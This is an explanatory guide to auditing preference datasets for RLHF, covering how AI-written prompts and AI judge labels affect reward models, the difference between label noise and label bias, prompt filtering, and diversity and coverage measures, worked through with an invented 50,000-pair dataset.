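# How to check AI-written prompts and AI labels in preference datasets

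## What AI systems write in a preference dataset and how it can mislead training

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between texts that developers use to teach a language model which answers people want. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two answers to it and a label marking the better answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these datasets important. Despite the method's name, language models now write many of the prompts, most of the answers and a large though unknown share of the labels. Anyone who trains on such a dataset, or relies on a model trained on it, needs a way to check whether the AI-written parts are sound.

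### From a label to a model's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they train the language model, now called the "policy", to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

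Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replied with only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether the reason was the name, the caution or the extra length. A reward model can only learn the reason from patterns across many other pairs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two on offer, and that both may be wrong.

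The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects labels to scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won the label, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The model assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

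Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the $n$ labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The loss is lower the further the labelled winner scores above the labelled loser. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum when the winner leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The "winner" is whichever answer was labelled as the winner, and the formula includes no measure of truth or usefulness, so a wrong label affects the scores in the same way as a right one.

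The policy then trains on a goal with two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first part is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for drifting from the model produced in the first stage. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits this but does not repair the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and fits the policy to the labels through the same Bradley-Terry formula, so bad labels also affect the policy in DPO.

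### Where AI takes over from people

A model, instead of a person, can write the prompt, write the answers, choose the label, or decide which pairs stay in the dataset (filtering).

The usual starting point for AI-written prompts is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3 to expand 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions. A simple rule removed new instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. AI labels go back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which asked a model which of two answers better fitted a written principle. It used the model's choices as labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

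Models wrote the answers even when people did all the labelling, but the number of contributing models changed. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts, drawn from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score them all, which yielded about 340,000 pairs.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then gave many developers confidence in AI labels by comparing a policy trained on them with one trained on human labels. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither distinguishable from a tie. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of its answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. These results are good evidence about average quality as raters perceive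 it, but weaker evidence about any quirk that the raters share with the AI labeller or fail to notice. Both policies wrote longer answers than the baseline trained on neither set of labels, and Lee and colleagues had to run a separate analysis to show that length did not explain the gains.

Filtering deserves more attention than it gets. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers generated several answers per prompt, had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and built pairs from answers with widely different scores. A model that compares or scores answers like this is called a judge. Here the judge determined which pairs were built as well as which answer won in each pair. When it missed a real difference between two answers, that pair never entered the dataset, so checking the labels later cannot reveal the omission.

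### How much of the data AI makes now

AI-written data has spread largely because it costs less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. AI has largely replaced human writers for the example answers used in the first training stage, except on the hardest problems. For preference labels, academic experiments find that AI does about as well as humans, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

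Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that its model Claude produces several kinds of data, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train future versions of Claude. Such arrangements make circularity, the use of related models to make, label or grade data, common in the field. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a general move from human labels to AI labels and warn that the AI labels can be systematically wrong.

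### Why the direction of errors matters more than their number

Every labeller makes errors, which can be label noise or label bias. Noise has no consistent direction, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, while bias consistently favours some feature of the answer, such as its length. The two affect training very differently but can't be distinguished by accuracy alone.

Suppose one answer in each pair is clearly longer, but length is unrelated to quality, so the longer answer should win half the time. Labeller N mislabels 20% of the pairs at random. Labeller L also mislabels 20%, but always in favour of the longer answer, so L mislabels 40% of the pairs that the shorter answer should win and none of the others.

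| | Labeller N (noise) | Labeller L (bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected share of labels for the longer answer | 50% | 70% |
| Likely range of that share in 100 pairs | 40–60% | 61–79% |
| Likely range in 10,000 pairs | 49–51% | 69–71% |
| Score bonus for being longer, with unlimited data | 0 | 0.85 |

The bottom row is the Bradley-Terry gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, that a reward model would fit if length were its only input. A hundred labels from N might favor long answers by chance, but that pattern would disappear with ten thousand. More labels from L only strengthen the wrong conclusion that longer answers are better. The policy then learns to raise its score by writing more.

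Random label errors shrink the reward gap between better and worse answers, and collecting more data does not restore it. Suppose the better answer would win 90% of comparisons under careful labelling, a gap of 2.2 in log-odds. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, it wins 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, but its advantage is smaller relative to the drift penalty. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) analyses this distortion mathematically and proposes a corrected loss.

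Experiments are consistent with the view that developers can often tolerate noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better answer and where guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.757 with half the labels randomised and 0.532 with all of them randomised. The losses were larger on reasoning and difficult chat questions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a run in which noise had flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance followed the same kind of curve as with clean labels, though the fit was looser, and the paper's theory predicts that curve only when there are more comparisons.

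Collecting more labels does not remove bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) leaves out sampling noise and derives what a reward model learns from a whole population's preferences. If raters favour answers that affirm the user's stated position, the reward favours agreement, and policy training can amplify it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, reach a similar conclusion about raters under stress. Shifts in judgement that scatter around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but shifts that persist in one direction remain, even when the raters work independently. The stress effect is a hypothesis that still needs testing, but the statistical argument holds for any labeller. It is especially relevant when one AI judge labels the whole dataset, because every label then reflects the same biases.

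Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data is low in noise and high in bias. Measurements support the claim about noise, though the models tested are now old. For *AlpacaEval*, an automatic evaluator, each of about 650 pairs of answers received four human labels. A single person's label disagreed with the majority of the other three 34.3% of the time. The GPT-4 judge, when asked repeatedly, disagreed with its own usual verdict 14.6% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an earlier project that simulated human raters, reports 35% for people and 10% for a GPT-4 labeller on a similar measure.

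The bias half of the rule is less well supported. *AlpacaEval* lists a bias of 28.4% for the GPT-4 judge and zero for people, but the human figure is zero by definition because bias is measured against the majority human label. The 28.4% includes every stable disagreement with that majority, whether or not the disagreements favour a particular kind of answer. *AlpacaEval* also measured the preference for longer answers directly, and there the difference was small. When one answer was noticeably longer, the judge chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time. So "low bias" in human data means that the labels are close to what people prefer on average, which may itself favour the wrong things. The rule is still useful for deciding what to check first, which is disagreement between raters for human labels and consistent preferences that repeated labelling hides for AI labels.

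### An invented dataset and the questions it raises

In an invented dataset of 50,000 preference pairs, one model wrote all the prompts. Models A and B each answered every prompt, and a third model, the judge, labelled one of the two answers as better. The developers also drew 600 pairs at random and had three people label each one independently. These 600 pairs are the reference sample for checking the judge's labels.

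At Lambert's prices, the judge's 50,000 labels cost less than $500 and the 1,800 human labels cost at least $1,800. Three human labels on every pair would have cost $150,000 or more, so the developers collected them for only 600 pairs. Those pairs are 1.2% of the dataset, and Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not generally remove the bias. The human labels are therefore more useful for measuring the judge's errors than for training.

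Auditing the invented dataset requires answering nine questions. Their order matters because measured agreement between the judge and people means little if the prompts are broken or the people labelled carelessly.

1. Does each prompt make sense, and could somebody answer it as it stands?
2. Do the 50,000 prompts, taken together, resemble what users will ask?
3. Are the human labels on the 600 pairs good enough to serve as a yardstick?
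4. How well do the judge's labels match the human ones, after an agreement coefficient has subtracted the matches that chance would produce?
5. Do the labels favour long answers, certain formatting, or whichever answer the judge read first?
6. Do the labels change, or go wrong more often, because of the social group that a text or its author brings to mind?
7. When a second judge agrees with the first, are both right, or do they make the same mistake?
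8. Are the prompt writer, models A and B, the judge and the future policy related closely enough for one model family's habits to pass for quality?
9. Can the developers correct the faults they find, and if they cannot, should they train on the dataset at all?

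## Checking AI-written prompts one at a time

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) gives an example of a prompt whose answers a labeller can't usefully compare: "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" One answer said 2 cm and the other said 2.5 cm. The prompt doesn't explain which monkey or which needle, so neither answer is better. If a judge has to choose one anyway, its label will look like any other in the dataset.

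### What a usable prompt needs

A usable prompt makes a clear request, supplies the information needed to answer it and does not rest on a false premise. It must also produce answers of differing quality, because a preference label records which answer is better. A question about the capital of France meets every requirement except the last, since two capable models will both say Paris.

Lee, Lee and Chang had a language model score prompts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria: clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format. The needle prompt scored 1 on clarity, specificity, completeness and answerability.

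Some low-scoring prompts are worth keeping. A request for dangerous information scores badly on safety, but a dataset meant to teach refusals needs such requests. "Write something about animals" scores 2 on specificity, but users do write such prompts, and the answers can differ widely in quality. A false premise is harmful when it is accidental and both answers accept it, but it can be useful when the prompt writer included it deliberately to test whether an answer corrects it. Prompts with a deliberate false premise should carry a note so that labellers know to reward the correction.

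### Why ties produce near-random labels

Suppose the true quality scores of the answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Two answers drawn at random then differ by about $1.13s$ on average. With $s = 1$, a gap of that size gives the better answer a 76% chance of being labeled the better one under the Bradley-Terry model. With $s = 0.1$, the chance is only 53%. The average quality of the answers doesn't affect these chances.

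If a question has a right answer and a model gives it with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one of two independent answers is correct is $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% at $p = 0.5$, 32% at $p = 0.8$, 10% at $p = 0.95$ and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes choosing tasks that the model solved in 0% to 80% of repeated attempts. The upper limit removes tasks that the model solves so often that there is little to compare. Tasks that the model never solved stay in, but each task has a reference solution, which an ordinary preference pair lacks.

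Near-ties also have a large effect on training. A pair's effect on the scores is proportional to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the labelled winner. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the winner leads by 2. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use this to argue for choosing pairs with small gaps. They measured the gap in each pair with a model already trained with DPO and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. Models trained on that 10% beat models trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of comparisons.

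Their result supports keeping close calls with sound labels, but not true ties, where whatever tipped the judge gets the same large weight. If the judge tends to pick the longer answer, a label that is random with respect to quality can still add label bias. The ranking also puts pairs with negative gaps first, where the measuring model scores the labelled loser higher. Some of these will be instructive hard cases and others labelling errors.

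### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of prompts from the whole dataset. Reviewers should judge each prompt before they see its answers, because a fluent answer can make a broken prompt look sensible. They can then read the answers to look for ties.

In *DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026), one of the authors checked a random sample of 500 AI-written instructions with their answers, and accepted 96.8% of the instructions written for one mathematics benchmark and 92.4% of those for a medical one. A second reviewer with no stake in the result would have shown how much these rates depend on one person's standards.

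In the invented dataset, people read 500 of the 50,000 prompts and reject 40, or 8%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The whole dataset therefore probably contains between 2,800 and 5,200 bad prompts. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 2,800 reviewed prompts. The margin covers only the luck of the draw, and reviewers who are too strict or too lenient will shift the estimate however many prompts they read.

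The sample lets the developers estimate the rate of bad prompts but identifies only 40 of them. To find the rest, they need an automatic filter, and developers now commonly use language models for this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that flags tasks with unclear or contradictory requests. For *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, two models reviewed the prompts and answers, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. If people inspect only the prompts a filter kept, they can estimate how many bad ones remain but not how many good ones it removed. To estimate how many good ones it removed, they need to label a sample drawn before filtering.

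### Scores from several sampled answers

A filter can use the answers that a prompt draws. The developers sample $N$ answers to prompt $x$, score each with a reward model, and compute the mean and the spread:

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j), \qquad d(x) = \max_j r(x,y_j) - \min_j r(x,y_j)$$

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, treat a low mean as a sign of a difficult prompt. They worked with about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and found that ten answers per prompt gave a stable estimate. When they sorted the prompts into quarters by mean score, the quarters matched GPT-4o's difficulty ratings in more than 85% of the cases they checked. They then trained models with DPO on the hardest quarter and, separately, on equally many prompts from the other three quarters. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length:

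| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts helped every model, but helped the two weaker ones less. Training on only the easiest 30% raised Tulu's win rate from 34.4% with the full dataset to 38.9%. That gain is probably somewhat inflated, since 30% was also the share that worked best on AlpacaEval 2 among those tried. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the gain was 1.3 points.

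Xiao and colleagues also tried taking the winning answers to hard prompts from a much larger model, but this did not help. They conclude that the limit is the capacity of the model being trained, and the near-equal results for Llama fit that view. A prompt's difficulty therefore depends partly on the model being trained. All three models are small by 2026 standards, so developers should sample answers from the model they intend to train before they discard any prompts as too hard.

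Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, judge a prompt by the score of its worst answer and the spread of scores instead of the mean score. They reason that an unclear prompt leaves the user's meaning open, so some answers miss it, which lowers the worst score and widens the gap between best and worst. Their filter keeps prompts with a small gap and a worst answer that scores well and is not too short. They started from about 190,000 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot, with 64 answers to each in the main experiments. Filtering raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 9.4 points compared with training on the unfiltered prompts.

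When Lee, Lee and Chang tried the same filter on UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate was 8.6%, down from 11.9% with no filtering. The most likely explanation is that UltraFeedback is already curated, so it has less to remove than raw chat logs, which contain a lot of nonsense. In a test with 16 answers per prompt, the average scores imply a gap between best and worst answers of 0.065 for prompts rated low in quality and 0.058 for prompts rated high, so a threshold on the gap can do little to separate the two groups.

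Thresholds do not transfer between reward models either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies the *R.I.P* filter with a maximum gap of 1. On the scale that Lee, Lee and Chang used, where even the best answers averaged about 0.15, the same limit would remove almost nothing.

The mean also may not be comparable across prompts, because Bradley-Terry training uses only the gap between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on a poetry prompt may not indicate the same quality as a 3 on a tax question. The match with GPT-4o suggests that the mean is still informative, but a low mean may partly reflect the topic. The spread avoids this problem because it is a gap between the scores of answers to one prompt.

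| Scores of the sampled answers | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| High and nearly equal | The prompt is easy and the label near-random | Remove most such prompts |
| Low and nearly equal | The prompt is too hard or unanswerable, or the reward model scores the topic low | Have a person read it |
| Very far apart | The prompt is ambiguous, or it is a fair question that only some answers get right | Have a person read it |
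| Moderately apart, with a good best answer | The prompt allows a useful comparison | Keep it |

Developers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation in a row applies. For questions with one right answer, they can also count how often the sampled answers agree. Xu and colleagues discard questions with too little agreement because they think conflicting answers indicate ambiguity. In a preference dataset, complete agreement is also a warning sign, because it leaves no reason to prefer one answer over another.

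### Model ratings of public datasets

Asking a model to rate the prompt directly takes less compute, since it requires no extra answers. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt's task type, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both answers.

The model rated more than 75% of prompts "good" or "excellent" in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and Code-Preference-Pairs. In HelpSteer, the fifth dataset, it rated 35% of prompts "average" or worse because they lacked context or left the user's aim unclear. The labels looked less reliable than the prompts. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, the reward model scored the labelled winner above the loser in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining pairs could contain wrong labels, reward-model errors or near-ties. In HelpSteer,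 the score differences clustered around zero, which suggests near-ties.

Better-rated prompts generally had higher-scoring winners, but coding prompts were an exception. Many coding prompts rated "very poor" had contradictory or missing requirements, but the models still produced working programs by making reasonable assumptions.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a filtered mixture from all five datasets. They kept pairs with a well-rated prompt and a winner that outscored the loser, and applied further cut-offs to the scores. The resulting 170,000 pairs slightly beat TuluDPO, the best single dataset, on average across 14 benchmarks, but did worse on instruction following and coding. The filter had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs with high-scoring winners and prompts rated only "average". The last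 addition raised the average score from 55.4 to 56.0 with Llama and from 61.6 to 62.1 with Qwen. The gains are small, but they show that an "average" rating alone is a poor reason to discard a prompt, and that a quality filter can reduce a dataset's coverage.

### Quality or the judge's taste

Model ratings are least trustworthy when they compare human prompts with AI-written ones. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to rate instructions from several datasets. It generally rated the synthetic instructions as better and harder than the human-written ones. They may have been, or the model may give higher ratings to complete sentences and explicit constraints, which models tend to write and hurried users do not. HelpSteer's low ratings raise the same doubt, since people wrote the prompts in its second version.

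Training results from Jiang and colleagues give mixed evidence, since high ratings went with better training in one synthetic dataset but not in another. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 100,000 prompts from each of three sources, so the results could not be due to different models writing the answers. Their own synthetic prompts did best, with an average benchmark score of 33.7. A mixture of existing datasets, which included human-written prompts, scored 31.3, and Magpie, an earlier synthetic dataset, scored 30.0.

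Magpie's results also depended on the grading method. It beat the mixture 32.6 to 30.4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the winner, but lost 36.8 to 43.3 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. This is consistent with AI-written prompts partly teaching a style that AI judges rate highly, though the two benchmarks also test different skills. Combining the new synthetic prompts with the mixture worked better than using either alone, so the lower-rated prompts contributed something that the ratings did not capture.

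A direct test uses matched pairs, two versions of a text that differ in only one feature. The developers take human-written prompts, correct the spelling and punctuation without changing the request, and have the judge rate both versions. If the corrected versions get higher ratings but people find both equally easy to answer, the judge is biased toward polished writing. In a dataset written entirely by one model, this bias would inflate the ratings of nearly every prompt, especially if that model is related to the judge.

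### Measuring a filter on the invented dataset

The developers of the invented dataset run a model-based filter on the 500 prompts that people have already reviewed. It flags 30 of the 40 bad prompts and 46 of the 460 good ones.

| | People reject | People accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 30 | 46 | 76 |
| Filter keeps | 10 | 414 | 424 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Recall, the share of bad prompts that the filter catches, is 30/40, or 75%. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are bad, is 30/76, or 39%. Filtering lowers the share of bad prompts from 8% to 2.4% (10 of the 424 prompts kept).

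Accuracy would be misleading here. The filter's labels match people's on 444 of the 500 prompts, or 89%, but a filter that never flagged anything would match on 92%. The recall figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 bad prompts, and its 95% range is about 60% to 86%. If the developers used the same 500 prompts to choose the filter's threshold, the true recall is probably lower, and they should measure it again on a fresh sample.

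The filter would flag about 7,600 of the 50,000 prompts, of which 3,000 would be bad and 4,600 good. About 1,000 bad prompts would remain among the 42,400 it keeps. Discarding every flagged prompt would remove a tenth of the good ones, which may be acceptable if the good prompts removed are similar to the good prompts kept. If the filter mostly flags short or informal prompts, the developers would do better to have people read the 7,600 flagged prompts.

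A third option is to rewrite weak prompts. Lee, Lee and Chang did this with GPT-4o at about $0.0026 per prompt, which would come to $20 here, plus the cost of new answers and labels. In their main experiment with Llama 3 8B, the rewrites raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 11.9% to 18.8%, but the gain shrank to about two points when a different reward model chose the labels. Their method for selecting prompts to rewrite agreed with a human majority in 23 of 30 cases. People who compared 60 prompts with their rewrites found that 8.3% of the rewrites changed the task altogether. For example, one prompt asked how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew, and its rewrite gave instructions for using a knife safely.

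## Checking whether the prompt set covers real use

A dataset of fifty thousand clear, answerable prompts can still be poor. The prompts may repeat a few hundred requests in different words, leave out subjects that users often raise, or all read as if the same patient, articulate person wrote them. If a subject is missing, the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores responses about it, and the policy then trains on those scores. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) concluded that data quality mostly helps a model on tasks like those in its training data, while diversity mostly helps on unfamiliar ones. They also found that quality and diversity often trade off. Djuhera and colleagues encountered this trade-off when their quality filter removed too many information-seeking prompts.

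### Near-duplicates

The duplicate rate is the share of prompts that developers must remove so that no two remaining prompts are more similar than a chosen threshold. For large sets, they often use MinHash, a fast way to approximate Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of words (or word sequences) that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. "Write a poem about autumn rain" and "Write a poem about winter snow" share four of eight words, so their similarity is 0.5. "Compose verses on rain in October" asks for almost the same thing as the first prompt but shares only one of eleven words with it, so their similarity is 0.09.

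A duplicate rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. Jiang and colleagues, who built prompts from web pages, used a threshold of 0.7, which would keep both poem requests. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used 0.4, which would drop one of them. They compared the synthetic texts with each other, then with the human dataset that supplied the generator's examples, because a model may copy its examples.

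Embeddings catch many of the paraphrases that word overlap misses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grouped prompts whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.85 and kept one from each group. Together with some basic cleaning, this cut 1.92 million conversations, most of them started by people, to 690,000. Real users repeat each other a lot, so a high duplicate rate in a synthetic set is worrying only if real prompts have a lower rate under the same procedure.

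Duplicates in preference data multiply the weight of whatever the judge happened to prefer on one request. If copies end up in both the training and test sets, they also make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

### Diversity scores

The most common diversity score is one minus the mean cosine similarity of the embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For $n$ prompts with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the score is

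$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Jiang and colleagues computed this score for 10,000 instructions from each of seven datasets. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, scored 0.93. Magpie, whose instructions all came from a single model, scored 0.92. The lowest score was 0.84.

Magpie could be much less varied than real use despite its similar $D$, because $D$ hardly changes near the top of its range. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 prompts consists of 100 unrelated prompts, each copied 100 times. About 1% of all pairs are identical, so $D$ is 0.99. If all 10,000 prompts were unrelated, $D$ would be 1. A hundredfold difference in variety changes $D$ by only 0.01, which is also the gap between Magpie and WildChat.

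Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this flaw. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between every two prompts, with 1s on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of different prompts. If four prompts form two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the sum in the exponent is $\ln 2$, and the score is 2. Four unrelated prompts would score 4. The dataset of 100 prompts copied 100 times scores 100, and doubling the number of distinct prompts doubles the score.

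*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure with a setting called the order, which controls how much common items count relative to rare ones. It recommends an infinite order for finding duplicates and an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. For example, if 500 of 1,000 prompts are copies of one request and the other 500 are all unrelated, the score is about 465 at order 0.1, 45 at the ordinary order of 1, and 2 at infinite order. A large gap between the low-order and high-order scores therefore points to a varied dataset with one heavily repeated request.

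The Vendi score is practical here if the similarity is a simple product of embeddings, because a shortcut then keeps computing time proportional to the number of prompts. Without the shortcut, computing the score requires finding the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 table, which is slow. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster alternative called DCScore.

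More seriously, neither $D$ nor the Vendi score compares prompts with real use. Random nonsense would score well on both. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that their synthetic dataset had the highest Vendi score of those they compared, but all the others were synthetic too, so the ranking isn't evidence that it covers what users ask.

Direct comparisons suggest that AI-written text is narrower. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) compared 100,000 short conversations written by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 100,000 message pairs from the web forum 4chan, and with versions of those messages that the model had rewritten to remove abuse. In samples of 10,000, the synthetic conversations had more overlap in two-word sequences than the rewritten messages (0.012 on average, against 0.0038), and their embeddings were closer together (an average distance of 0.99, against 1.1). On a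 two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the synthetic conversations lay apart from the forum messages and formed several dense clumps. The separation is unsurprising, because forum posts aren't chatbot conversations. The clumps are better evidence of narrowness, although they all came from one generation prompt and one older model.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found a similar pattern in answers rather than prompts. People and 12 models answered the same questions, and the human answers scored 89.15 for lexical diversity, against 79.60 for the models. Some of that gap may come from length, since the models wrote about three times as much and longer texts have more chances to overlap. The two sets of answers differed by only 0.02 on one minus mean cosine similarity. The paper also found that training on answers from several models narrowed the trained model's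 output less than training on answers from one model. This indirectly supports using more than one prompt writer, which the developers of the invented dataset did not do.

### Topic shares

To measure coverage, the developers need a sample of real requests, ideally from their own users. In the invented example, they sort real and synthetic prompts into three topics.

| Topic | Real use | Synthetic set | Synthetic prompts |
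|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 60% | 30,000 |
| Writing | 35% | 35% | 17,500 |
| Personal advice | 25% | 5% | 2,500 |

The total variation distance between two sets of shares $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20$$

So a fifth of the prompts, or 10,000, would have to change topic for the synthetic set to match real use.

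The total variation distance depends on how the prompts are categorized. Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it, so using only three broad topics can hide differences. For example, the distance is still 0.20 if the synthetic advice prompts are all about careers while users mostly ask about illness and family. Very fine categories inflate the distance because chance differences between small samples add up. Measuring the distance between two random halves of the real prompts shows how much of it is due to chance. Total variation also gives little weight to rare topics. If a topic that makes up 1% of real use, such as medical emergencies, is missing from the synthetic prompts, it adds only 0.01 to the distance.

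Public chat logs are a convenient substitute for a developer's own data but can be badly unrepresentative. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) searched such logs for prompts on six political topics and found about 1,300. Only four concerned the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran, because the logs predated it. Among prompts that shared or asked for an opinion on immigration, 44 leaned to one side of the debate and ten to the other. Chalkidis does not treat the collection as representative of what users ask.

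A prompt set should sometimes differ from real use. Developers may want to over-represent rare requests where a bad answer does serious harm, and to choose a mix of difficulty that suits the model they are training. They still need to know how common each kind of request is in real use, so that any difference is deliberate.

### Telling real prompts from synthetic ones

Topic shares reveal nothing about who seems to be asking. Users differ in expertise, patience, first language and dialect (dialect text is scarce in preference data), and nobody can list every such difference in advance. A classifier can search for them. The developers mix equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts, train the classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

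$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is now the distance between the two sets on everything the classifier can use. If it could use only topic, its best strategy in the invented example would be to guess "synthetic" for coding, "real" for advice, and either one for writing. It would be right 60% of the time.

Accuracy near 50% means that the real and synthetic prompts are alike or that the classifier is weak. High accuracy on fresh prompts shows that they differ, but the difference may be trivial, such as a capital letter at the start of every synthetic prompt. The developers should find out which features the classifier relies on, remove the trivial ones and test again. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) shows that such classifiers fit the limited human sample they were trained on and fail to capture the wider variety of human writing, so a classifier trained on WildChat prompts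 tests for resemblance to WildChat rather than to real prompts in general.

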